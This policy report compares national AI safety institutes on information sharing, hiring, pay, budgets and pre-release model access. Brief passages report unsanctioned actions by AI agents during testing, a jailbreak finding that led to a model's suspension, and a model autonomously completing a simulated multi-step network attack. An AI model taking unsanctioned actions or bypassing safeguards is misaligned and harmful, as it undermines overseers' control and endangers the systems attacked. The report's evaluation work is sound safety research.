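Thurnherr's 2025 proposal for the British and American institutes is a useful guide to what a small member can realistically expect. Under the proposal, an institute first asks whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, agreement or capacity. If it would, the institute asks whether a company owns the information, and whether a leak would help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security. If the answers are clearly no, it shares the information. If they are unclear, it decides case by case. If any answer is yes, it withholds the information from the network but may give it to a trusted ally.

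| Thurnherr's category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of AI incidents |
| Decide case by case | Early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, results once a model is public |
| Keep from the network for now | Unreleased models and results from testing them, company secrets, reports of cyberattacks on developers |

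The first category covers most of what a new institute needs to start, but much of it is already public, including the Inspect software. Membership adds more in the second category, where a member can ask how a test worked in practice or see research before publication. It adds least in the third, which contains the warnings a government would most want to hear early.

Thurnherr has good reasons for drawing the line there. If a company learned that ten governments held its secrets, it might stop sharing them with the British and American institutes. Criminals can also learn from detailed methods for getting a model to do something dangerous. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, even if all of them are careful.

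Still, the rule leaves a small state exposed. Suppose testers in London find that an unreleased model is very good at breaking into software that banks use. Under Thurnherr's scheme, Kenya wouldn't get the result through the network, even though Kenyan banks may run the same software. The London institute could send a warning that names the software and the fix but not the model or the method. Thurnherr suggests that institutes could share less detailed versions of sensitive reports on cyberattacks, and the same approach could work here. The network would need to agree before an emergency who receives such warnings and how fast.

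### Other people's results and too few people

Results shared by larger members may not suit a small state. Singapore and South Korea's study of leaks showed how much a score can depend on which institute built the test, so a third country would need to know which version best matched its own use. Laws and customs also differ between countries. Canada judged answers in Cantonese by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, a reasonable choice for Canada that makes the results less useful in Hong Kong. Tanzania would have a similar problem with Kiswahili answers judged by Kenyan standards.

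Learning from the same few institutes also carries a risk. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which members avoid duplicating work and so fail to catch one another's mistakes. A small state could help by repeating an important test with its own speakers and tools, but it would need more than the right to assess another institute's output.

The shortage of people may be the hardest problem. Most languages in the second test had few markers and little cross-checking. South Korea had four people review some answers, and they often disagreed with one another or changed their minds. With fewer reviewers, these inconsistencies go unnoticed. The Kenyan team recommended investing in markers fluent in Swahili and in AI judges trained for the language. If two of the team's four named staff left for better-paid jobs, Kenya would keep its seat in the network but could probably contribute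 little.

Computing power is scarce too. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations Development Programme figure that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough of it. They want each participant in a joint test to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part, including its scoring. They also call for multi-year funding and for checks on automatic judges in every language. Their case for long-term support is convincing, because a team that has to reapply for computing credits after every project can't follow a model from one version to the next.

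Giving every participant a part to lead is harder, since it could slow a test down and make the results less comparable. Kenya could instead start by running its own fraud tasks on an open-weight model, with Singapore checking the set-up. Sunbird's experience suggests that a small study doesn't have to use much computing power. Kenya would also find out which of its difficulties come from a lack of equipment and which from a lack of experience, which it can't learn while Singapore runs everything.

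### Britain's offer

A bilateral agreement can go further than network membership, as Australia's agreement with Britain does. The two institutes will share what they learn about new AI abilities, do research together and exchange staff, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Staff exchanges would probably help a small state most, because someone who spends six months helping to test models in London can bring the skills home, even if the agreement later ends.

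Britain had reason to expect other countries to want such agreements. After the institute published its findings on Mythos, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). But the partners she named were France, Germany and Canada, which all have far more resources than Kenya.

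On 30 November 2026 Burnham made a broader offer, saying he was opening up the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries to help keep frontier models safe, according to 10 Downing Street. The announcement set no conditions, price or starting date and named no countries. Downing Street mentioned another £500 million from the Budget but didn't promise any of it to foreign partners, and that money also has to pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

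Britain can offer training and methods more easily than access to models. Its agreements with developers depend on confidentiality. Its own access is also uncertain, because the White House wants American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers get them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A small state that takes up Britain's offer would do better to ask for a few staff places at the institute and help with testing an open-weight model in its own languages. The institute would still have to find people to supervise the visiting staff, while also serving the companies that Burnham invited to use its services on the day of the offer.

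## Speed of set-up, hiring and pay

The obvious objections to putting a safety institute inside a ministry are that the civil service hires slowly and pays too little to compete with AI companies for staff. The usual reply is that a government can relax its own rules for work it considers important enough. Britain is the main test of that reply, and its record supports it better on speed than on pay.

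### From announcement to first tests

In the table, "by" means that something had happened by that date and may have happened earlier.

| | United Kingdom | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Taskforce in April 2023, institute in November 2023 | Designation in May 2024 of a centre open since June 2022 | November 2023 |
| Technical staff at work | By November 2023 | From 2022 on privacy and digital trust; still hiring for the new role in October 2024 | By November 2024 |
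| First evaluation | By November 2023 | By September 2024 | By November 2024 |
| First public technical work | By April 2024 (the Inspect software) | By November 2024 (the network's pilot test) | By November 2024 (the network's pilot test) |

Britain took about seven months from announcing its taskforce to testing models. The United States signed its first agreements with developers nine months after announcing its institute, and within a year it was co-leading the network's pilot. Britain's lead is smaller than it looks, because its taskforce had already been working for half a year when the two countries announced their institutes in the same month.

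Singapore had tested a frontier model within four months of the designation but was still hiring a month later. Using an existing body meant it didn't have to spend time setting up a payroll or finding a building, but it still had to spend time finding people with the right skills.

The American case is harder to explain by housing alone. The US institute was housed in NIST, an established agency that had had a faster way to hire scientists since 2019. Britain's taskforce was new, and the British institute agreed its special hiring arrangement only in 2024, after it had started testing. The arrangement therefore can't explain Britain's quick start, though it probably helped the team grow to more than 100 technical staff. The early speed more likely came from the prime minister's interest and the money and contacts that came with it, but this is a guess based on only three countries.

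### How Britain made an exception

British law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit, after a fair and open competition. The same law lets the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of civil service hiring, make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. The Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives two examples: the census, which needs many statisticians once every ten years, and AI, where the civil service struggles to recruit.

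*Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (Civil Service Commission, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute went to the commission in 2024. DSIT, then the institute's parent department, argued that the team had to work fast to meet an urgent goal and that the skills didn't exist elsewhere in government. The commission responded with "class approvals", which set conditions for a type of job and for how the institute must assess candidates, and allow it to hire a small number of people within those conditions. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioural interviews.

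The commission started with a small pilot, expanded it as the institute improved its reporting, and then raised the number of exceptions DSIT could use. It monitors whether the institute keeps to the conditions, and it publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. These checks matter because open competition also stops ministers from giving jobs to their friends, or from filling a testing team with political allies or people from one AI company.

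According to the Civil Service Commission, specialists in this field normally expect about a week between applying and starting work. The Commission doesn't claim that the AI Security Institute hires that fast, and this is unlikely because applicants for technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and then have two to four interviews, according to the institute's *Careers*. An organised team could do all this in a few weeks, which would still be quick for a government.

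Security vetting is a separate obstacle. The institute can hire almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor visas, but the more common clearances usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every job needs clearance, but a researcher who moves from San Francisco to London may have to wait years before joining the most secret work.

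The exceptions are also temporary. In a letter to departments, the commission's chair gave two years as the limit for an initial exception (Stuart, 2024). Two years is long enough to build a set of tests but short for alignment research. When the period ends, the institute needs another approval or a different contract, or the researcher has to compete for the job.

Political priority helped, since the urgency of the government's goal was half of DSIT's case. But the institute also had to satisfy a regulator that ministers don't control, and another country's regulator may be less flexible. The commission has since offered the same approach to other organisations. A government could therefore use it for an institute outside the centre of power, though that institute would then compete with more public bodies for the same people.

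### How NIST and a Singaporean university hire

NIST says it sorts its scientists' jobs by career path and then into broad pay bands, instead of using the standard federal pay grades. This gives managers more room to pay a strong candidate well without rewriting the job. NIST can also use "direct-hire authority", which lets a federal agency skip much of the usual ranking of applicants when qualified people are scarce. ExecutiveGov (2019) reported that NIST had extended this authority to its three highest bands of scientists and engineers.

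The US centre uses direct-hire authority for some of its most specialised jobs. NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* advertised one of them, and NIST used the same authority to look for someone to test AI models built for biology. It cited a "severe shortage of candidates" in both notices. Direct hire shortens the process but doesn't make it immediate. When the centre advertised for an AI research scientist in December 2025, it accepted applications for 25 days, more than three times as long as British applicants are said to expect the whole process to take.

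Direct hire doesn't raise the pay ceiling. NIST's February 2026 advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, offered up to $197,200, the highest annual rate in NIST's pay chart, *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026). That rate already includes an increase of about 34% for local labour costs.

A separate federal power, critical position pay, allows salaries above the normal limits for particular jobs. In August 2026 the government set the default maximum for these jobs at the top rate of its pay scale for senior political appointees, according to ModernAction's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026). The centre could use this power for a chief scientist, but it is meant for individual jobs, so it would do little to raise a whole team's pay.

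In Singapore, Nanyang Technological University employs the centre's researchers, so the institute needs no exception from civil service rules to hire them. A university can normally hire a researcher once a grant covers the salary, and it can offer posts for doctoral students and visiting professors, which a ministry doesn't have. But these jobs usually last only as long as the grant.

### What the jobs pay

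The British institute advertises technical jobs at five levels. Each salary adds a "technical allowance" to ordinary civil service base pay. The table converts pounds to dollars at the October 2026 rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which put £120 million at $161 million. The technical salaries come from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, and the director's salary comes from its June 2026 advert, *Director AISI*.

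| Job | Advertised pay | Approximate US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| UK technical, level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | $87,000–$101,000 |
| UK technical, level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | $114,000–$127,000 |
| UK technical, level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | $141,000–$154,000 |
| UK technical, level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | $168,000–$181,000 |
| UK technical, level 7 | £145,000 | $195,000 |
| UK director | £100,000–£162,500 | $134,000–$218,000 |
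| US research scientist, December 2025 | $120,579–$195,200 | Same |
| US technical staff, February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 | Same |

The British and American governments offer technical specialists almost exactly the same top salary. Britain's lowest salary is much lower, although its lowest level is probably for less experienced people than the American jobs, and exchange rates are a poor guide to what a salary buys in London or San Francisco. The comparison does not support the idea that a ministry institute must pay less than one in a standards agency.

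The allowance makes this possible. At level 7, it adds £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605, nearly doubling it. DSIT advertised a strategy job at the institute at £54,415 with no such allowance. A technical specialist at the highest level can also earn more than a director hired at the lower end of the director's pay range. This is rare in a civil service and shows how far the government was willing to depart from its usual pay practice.

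Pay has been less flexible since then. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of a 2025 advert, lists the same £65,000 to £75,000 for level 3 as the institute offered in August 2026. The base had risen by £4,130 between the two, but the institute had cut the allowance by the same amount. New recruits gained only a larger pension contribution, worth about £1,200 a year, because the employer pays 28.97% of the base and nothing on the allowance. Inflation has probably reduced the real value of the salary by more than that.

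AI companies pay more than this and can add shares that may become extremely valuable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that the British institute recruits well anyway. Its adverts offer access to several companies' unreleased models, plenty of computing power and freedom from product deadlines, which may explain why. Staff at a developer normally see only their own company's unreleased models. The institute could become less attractive if it lost access to the models or if each one took up so much time that nobody could do research.

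Low pay may do more harm later, when staff have children or want to buy a house in London and two years of testing frontier models have made them more attractive to developers. In late November 2026, the institute's careers page described Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Senior people also leave successful organisations, and nothing on the page indicates that either left because of money.

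### Budgets, headcounts and two ratios

Press reports differ on the ratio between the British and American budgets. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), put the US centre's budget at $10 million a year and the British institute's at about eight times that. Transformer reported about $15 million for the US centre in 2026 and almost six times as much for Britain.

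Most of the difference comes from the American figure. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. Transformer added $5 million, half of a $10 million loan that the centre receives over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Both figures are reasonable, but the smaller one is a better guide to how many permanent staff the centre can afford, because the loan is temporary and the centre will presumably have to repay it.

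If the institute receives Britain's £240 million evenly over the four years from 2026–27, it will get £60 million a year, or about $80 million. That is eight times $10 million, as the Associated Press reports, and a little over five times $15 million. Transformer's figure of "almost six" times implies a British budget closer to $90 million, so Transformer may have used a different year or exchange rate.

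Neither ratio seems to include the latest increase. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. If it covers four years, it would raise the institute's average funding to £90 million a year, about 12 times the US centre's regular funding. If it covers three, the period the Treasury gave for a smaller AI research body in the same package, the institute would get a total of about £100 million a year for those three years.

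The £120 million appears to be the institute's 24% share of the £500 million from the Budget that 10 Downing Street mentioned. The rest is harder to trace because the published lists group the items differently. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts £415 million for AI security, made up of the institute's £120 million, £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that finds software weaknesses and £60 million for a "cyber shield".

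Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £154 million for cyber defences and £40 million for a new unit that will investigate incidents with rogue AI agents. If the £154 million already includes the centre and the shield, the list totals £479 million, close to Downing Street's number. If not, it totals £609 million. Either way, most of the money goes to bodies that defend against AI threats, and the institute can count on only its own £120 million.

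Dividing the whole grant for Singapore's centre by five gives an estimate of S$10 million a year, or nearly US$8 million at the exchange rates newspapers used for the British announcement in October. That is a little less than the US centre's regular funding, but Singapore's centre has other duties to pay for, and the US figure leaves out the specialists that the US centre borrows from other agencies.

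Official staff numbers are less complete. Transformer wrote that the British institute, with 100 or more technical staff, had more than three times as many staff as the US centre. The US centre therefore probably had about 30 people, or somewhat more if Transformer's comparison included British policy and operations staff. Twelve people from Singapore were credited on each of the network's two joint tests in 2025, but some may work for IMDA, and the institute may have other staff who did not take part.

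Money seems to limit the American centre more than the British institute. Paying 100 technical specialists at the highest level would cost the British institute under £17 million in salaries and pensions, less than 30% of a £60 million budget. It could raise all 100 salaries by £50,000 for another £5 million a year. Its pay therefore seems low mainly because of civil service rules and the political difficulty of paying officials more than the prime minister earns, which extra funding wouldn't change. In the United States, paying 33 people the maximum of $197,200 would cost $6.5 million before benefits, almost two-thirds of the regular budget. The American centre needs more money before it can hire many more people, whatever its rules allow.

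Congress has considered giving the centre more money. A bill that a House committee took up in June 2026 would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that the House's budget rules then allowed, according to Transformer. A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million, which is more than Britain's £60 million a year but probably less than Britain's new total. Congress would still have to appropriate any money it authorised.

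### What $3 million a year would buy

A small state can't copy either budget. Suppose it has $3 million a year, less than half the Singapore estimate. Calculating how many people it could employ requires four assumptions, and a finance ministry should replace each with its own figure.

1. The institute spends 20% of its budget, $600,000, on computing and on fees for using companies' models.
2. It sets aside $300,000 for translators, people who mark answers, and outside experts such as doctors.
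3. A specialist earns £90,000, the middle of Britain's level 4. With the British pension contribution that comes to about $139,000.
4. Payroll taxes, equipment, travel and office space add about $41,000, for a full cost of $180,000 per person.

The first two items leave $2.1 million for staff. At $180,000 each, that pays for 11 people, with $120,000 left for emergencies.

Three of the 11 staff would probably do no testing, because one has to lead the institute, one has to handle contracts, hiring and money, and one has to deal with ministries and the international network. The other eight could include three engineers to run the testing software, three people to design tests for local languages and public services, and two cyber specialists. The team could test open-weight models and models on public sale, check an AI system before a ministry buys it, and lead part of one of the network's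 joint tests.

The institute couldn't do much on biological or nuclear weapons, run large studies with human volunteers or pursue several lines of basic research. With only two cyber specialists, one resignation would halve the cyber team until the institute found a replacement.

The result changes a good deal with pay and computing costs:

| Full cost per person | Computing | Staff |
|---|---|---|
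| $100,000 | $600,000 | 21 |
| $180,000 | $600,000 | 11 |
| $180,000 | $1.2 million | 8 |
| $300,000 | $600,000 | 7 |

The first row might suit a country with lower salaries, as long as its specialists don't take remote jobs with foreign companies. In the last row, a government that tries to compete with developers on pay would get seven people. Three would still be needed for management and liaison, leaving only four for testing. It might be better to pay two key specialists very well and train local graduates to work with them.

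Where an institute is housed matters more at this size than it does in Britain. An existing research centre already has people to run payroll and buy equipment, which could free one of the three non-testing posts for another specialist. But universities often charge a percentage of each grant for such services. If the host took 20%, or $600,000, the institute would lose enough money to employ three specialists and free perhaps one post. A government should therefore agree the charge before it designates a research centre. Putting the team in a ministry would avoid the charge, but it would help only if the ministry could hire specialists without a long competition.

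### Vacancies, turnover and time to hire

The claim that ministries are slow concerns the time they take to fill jobs, which an institute's launch date measures poorly. For each technical job, an institute could record the dates of approval, advertisement, offer, start and any clearance. Comparing British jobs filled under class approvals with similar jobs filled by open competition would show how much time the exception saves. If vetting caused most of the delay, further exceptions would hardly speed up hiring.

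The number of vacancies alone doesn't show how well an institute is hiring. An institute with many vacancies might be growing fast or failing to hire. The AI Security Institute had no technical jobs open in late November 2026, a month after the government announced the extra £120 million. It may have filled every post, or it may have been waiting for the new money or for its new parent department to approve more jobs. A more useful figure is the number of approved jobs that have stayed empty for more than, say, three months.

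The best evidence on pay would be which offers candidates refuse and why, how long staff stay, and where they go next. If most candidates accept but many leave for AI developers after 18 months, the institute should spend its money on keeping experienced staff. A high acceptance rate would be misleading if the best candidates never apply, and the institute would have to ask people at the companies why they don't. Turnover figures should also distinguish staff whose exceptions or grants ran out from those who chose to leave, because a longer contract might have kept the first group without a higher salary.

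The Civil Service Commission already receives regular reports on the British exceptions, so it could probably publish totals without identifying anyone. NIST could publish the same figures for direct hires, and the Singaporean centre could do so for researchers on its grant. If people hired under the British exception started within weeks and stayed about as long as researchers at NIST and the Singaporean centre, the old objection to ministry institutes would mostly no longer hold.

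## Access to unreleased models and depth of testing

Even good specialists are limited in what they can learn if they can test only models that anyone can already buy. The British institute, which is part of a ministry, has tested several of the most important models before release. Canada and Australia also house their institutes in ministries, but neither received Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, when Britain did, so being in a ministry is not enough to secure access. It may matter less than where the developers are, how skilled the testers are and what secret information they can use.

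### Kinds of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts access by how much of a model testers can see. With black-box access, they can question the model and see only its outputs. Grey-box access also shows them part of the inner workings, such as the scores it gives to possible next words. White-box access covers the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the design, the training data and the developer's own documents. The framework, which Google supported, is for companies and independent researchers who test closed models. It leaves out government testers, but the distinctions apply to them too.

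In practice, what government institutes can get from developers falls into five kinds.

- **Public interface.** Testers use the model as customers do, with all its safeguards. If it refuses a dangerous request, they can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or is only declining to use it.
- **Early access.** Testers get the model before release, while the developer can still fix what they find. They may see only its outputs, and the version they test may differ from the one that customers get.
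- **Reduced safeguards.** The developer supplies a version with weaker refusals and filters or none, such as the "helpful-only" models that the British institute requests.
- **Internal information.** The developer explains how the safeguards work, or shares tools and results that it keeps from the public.
- **Classified settings.** People with security clearances test the model on secure computers and can compare its answers with secret information.

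The table shows what is documented for the three main institutes.

| | United Kingdom | United States | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early access | Yes, including Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra | Yes, though NIST named no models in its May 2026 count | Exploring it with Microsoft in June 2026 |
| Reduced safeguards | Asks developers for it | Yes, frequently | None documented |
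| Internal information | Yes, from Anthropic and OpenAI for a joint project | Yes, for the same project | Anthropic has promised technical exchanges |
| Classified settings | Some staff have clearances, but few details are public | Yes, the developer agreements allow it | None documented |

Kenya has helped to test a closed model, but Singapore ran it.

These kinds of access can't be ranked on a single scale. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can look inside it for as long as they like, so a small institute could in principle examine such a model more closely than the British team could examine Mythos, although it would do so later. The British institute found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, which is roughly how much warning an institute loses if no developer will share a model with it.

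A developer also has reasons to refuse access besides hiding its faults. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of letting outsiders in, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and testers who keep their access after the work ends. They describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access because of such risks, and evaluators then lack the information they need to test properly. The form of an institute could matter a good deal here, because a department with vetted staff and secure buildings can reassure a company more easily than a university can. A university could, however, test on the developer's own computers or build one secure laboratory.

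### The tests of Mythos Preview

The most detailed public evidence of deep testing comes from Britain. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, the first of which is a set of capture-the-flag exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each exercise tests a particular skill in isolation, while a real attack requires dozens of steps across several machines.

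The institute therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it approached that limit, so a lower limit would have made it look less dangerous.

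The simulation was also easier than many real targets because it had no defenders and few of the usual defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say for sure how it would do against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that controls physical equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary IT part. CEPA summarised the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, which goes well beyond the institute's findings.

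A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from three to six completions of "The Last Ones" is weak evidence of progress because ten attempts is a small number. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result is somewhat better evidence, since no earlier model had completed that simulation.

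Single scores like these matter less than the series they belong to. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. A team that had started in 2026 couldn't have noticed this because it would have had no earlier results to compare with those of the new models.

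Such tests also become outdated quickly. By mid-May a model had completed both simulations, and the institute had already said that tests without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the most capable models. It planned new tests with active monitoring and people or software responding to the attack. Depth of testing therefore depends heavily on staff who can keep building harder tests. Even an institute that got every model early would soon have little to report if it stopped building them.

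The institute published its April findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, according to The Star. The testing may have taken longer than that, because the institute probably had the model before the announcement. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of very few organisations that had received Mythos and Fable before their launch, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

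Little of this work seems to have required a ministry. The institute needed skilled engineers, a lot of computing and permission from Anthropic. Being part of government probably helped it get that permission, and certainly made it easier to issue advice afterwards, since its cyber advice went out alongside that of the National Cyber Security Centre. Tests for biological or nuclear weapons would be harder to do outside government because they rely on secret information.

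### More than 40 American evaluations

For the US centre, there is a count of evaluations but much less detail. NIST's count to 5 May 2026 isn't comparable with the roughly 30 models the British institute had tested by late 2025, because one model may go through several evaluations and the US count includes work on models already on sale. The US centre averaged about two evaluations a month from its first agreements with developers in August 2024. With a staff of about 30, that rate suggests many of the evaluations were short or narrow, though specialists from other agencies may have done part of the work.

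In the summer of 2026, Transformer wrote that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. Developers publish these reports, called model cards or system cards, to describe a model's abilities and the tests it went through.

This is fairly strong evidence that the British institute does useful work, because a company has no obvious reason to invent weaknesses in its own product and credit a foreign government with finding them. It is much weaker evidence that the American centre found nothing. The claim covers two companies' documents from one short period, and the companies decided what to put in them. The centre may have asked them to leave its results out, or it may have tested for something else. For example, a chemist who concludes that a model gives no real help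 with nerve agents has done an important job but has no vulnerability to list.

Timing could also explain some of the gap. If the centre tested Mythos only days before it went offline, its findings may have come too late for a document Anthropic had already written. The administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June, so readers couldn't get the findings from the centre either.

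A count of vulnerabilities in published reports can miss serious ones. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) says the department cited an undisclosed national security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. The government considered this weakness serious enough to stop a major product, but the public learned of it only through the consequences.

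*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the defence think tank RUSI, describes the wider process as securitisation. When a government comes to see an issue as an urgent threat, a smaller circle of people makes the decisions, with less debate and disclosure than usual. The paper points to signs of this in the way officials talk about AI models and in the move from "safety" to "security" in the names of the bodies that test them. This makes institutes harder to compare, because the more seriously a government takes a finding, the less likely outsiders are to hear about it, and the centre with the best secret work could look the least productive.

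On balance, Britain has publicly shown more depth of testing, especially in cyber tests and in finding ways round safeguards. The American centre may match it on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where it can call on people and facilities that the British institute would have to find elsewhere in its own government. It would help if the centre published how many models it tested before release, how many days each test lasted and how many of its findings led the developer to change something. These details would not reveal anything dangerous.

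### The models Britain did not get

The order of 12 June was the first sign that Washington could cut off British testers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department let a group of trusted partners use the models again on 26 June and lifted all restrictions on 30 June.

In the same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The White House has since gained a say over which organisations get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*,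 which relays a CNBC report. The White House says the companies take part voluntarily, but CNBC's sources disagree.

In August, Britain's Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the consequences of losing access to the newest models, according to a Financial Times report that the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika summarised in *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, with relaxed safeguards, and gave it only to approved American organisations. The British institute didn't get it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had never left the institute out of its pre-release tests before. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, the previous week.

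The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He also defended the institute's record, saying that its "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". Focusing on such models is reasonable when staff are few, but it would be more reassuring if the institute had chosen to skip Mythos 5.1 rather than lacked access to it.

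On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* reports that a senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

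That explanation is plausible, since if a new model can break into software that American hospitals use, there is a case for repairing the software before more people get the model. The claim that the policy is long-standing is harder to judge. Britain had received Mythos Preview, Fable and Astra before their release, so either American officials had looked at each of them first or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

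It is also unclear whether the White House was behind Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says it was. But the launch came three weeks before the request became public, and Minval reports that British officials who suspected American pressure in early September had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment on the decision, and Bloomberg reported that it gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. At the launch, the company had said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as fast as possible.

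On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said the government had worked with Washington and the developers for weeks to "retain" access, including at a meeting that the King hosted in Scotland. By saying "retain", he avoided conceding a wider loss of access, which ministers had never confirmed, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

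Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days. The figure matches the time between the two newspaper reports, and nobody has published the dates on which the White House made and withdrew its request. The gap was about six weeks if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, and it may have been longer, because Narayan didn't say that the institute had received that model. Argon isn't good evidence of equal treatment either. Google said when it launched the model on 30 September that it was giving the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, so American officials may have had it for nearly two weeks when Narayan spoke.

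Narayan acknowledged that the arrangement might not last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His part in it is a good argument for the ministry form, since a minister could raise the matter with Washington and a university professor probably couldn't have. But the institute's form can't explain why it had access to Astra in late August and not to Mythos 5.1 in September, since its form, staff and minister hadn't changed.

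### Testing by consent

The dispute was mostly about governments, but the institute also depends on the companies. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned a voluntary system in which the government could see models only if the developers agreed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. It also argued that evaluations were useful for exploring what a model can do but weren't sufficient.

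Testers who need access to a company's next model may judge the current one too leniently. Without falsifying anything, they could describe a serious weakness in mild terms, let the developer delay a report until after the launch, or decide that a doubtful result needed another month of checking. Outsiders would find this very hard to detect, and the testers themselves might not notice they were doing it.

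The British institute seems willing to publish unfavourable findings. It has reported safety gaps in every leading model it tested and, in the summer of 2026, unsanctioned actions by agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A few weeks later, Anthropic left it out of a launch for the first time. The evidence suggests this was not a punishment, because Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, and OpenAI, whose model the institute had criticised in the same report, let it test Astra. Still, the order of events could have made a more nervous director more careful.

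Developers can also choose who tests their models. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported British fears that the US would end up doing all the reviews. The same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed the cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. More outside testing is welcome, but a company with several bodies to choose from can give more access to those it finds easiest to work with, and a government institute may not be among them.

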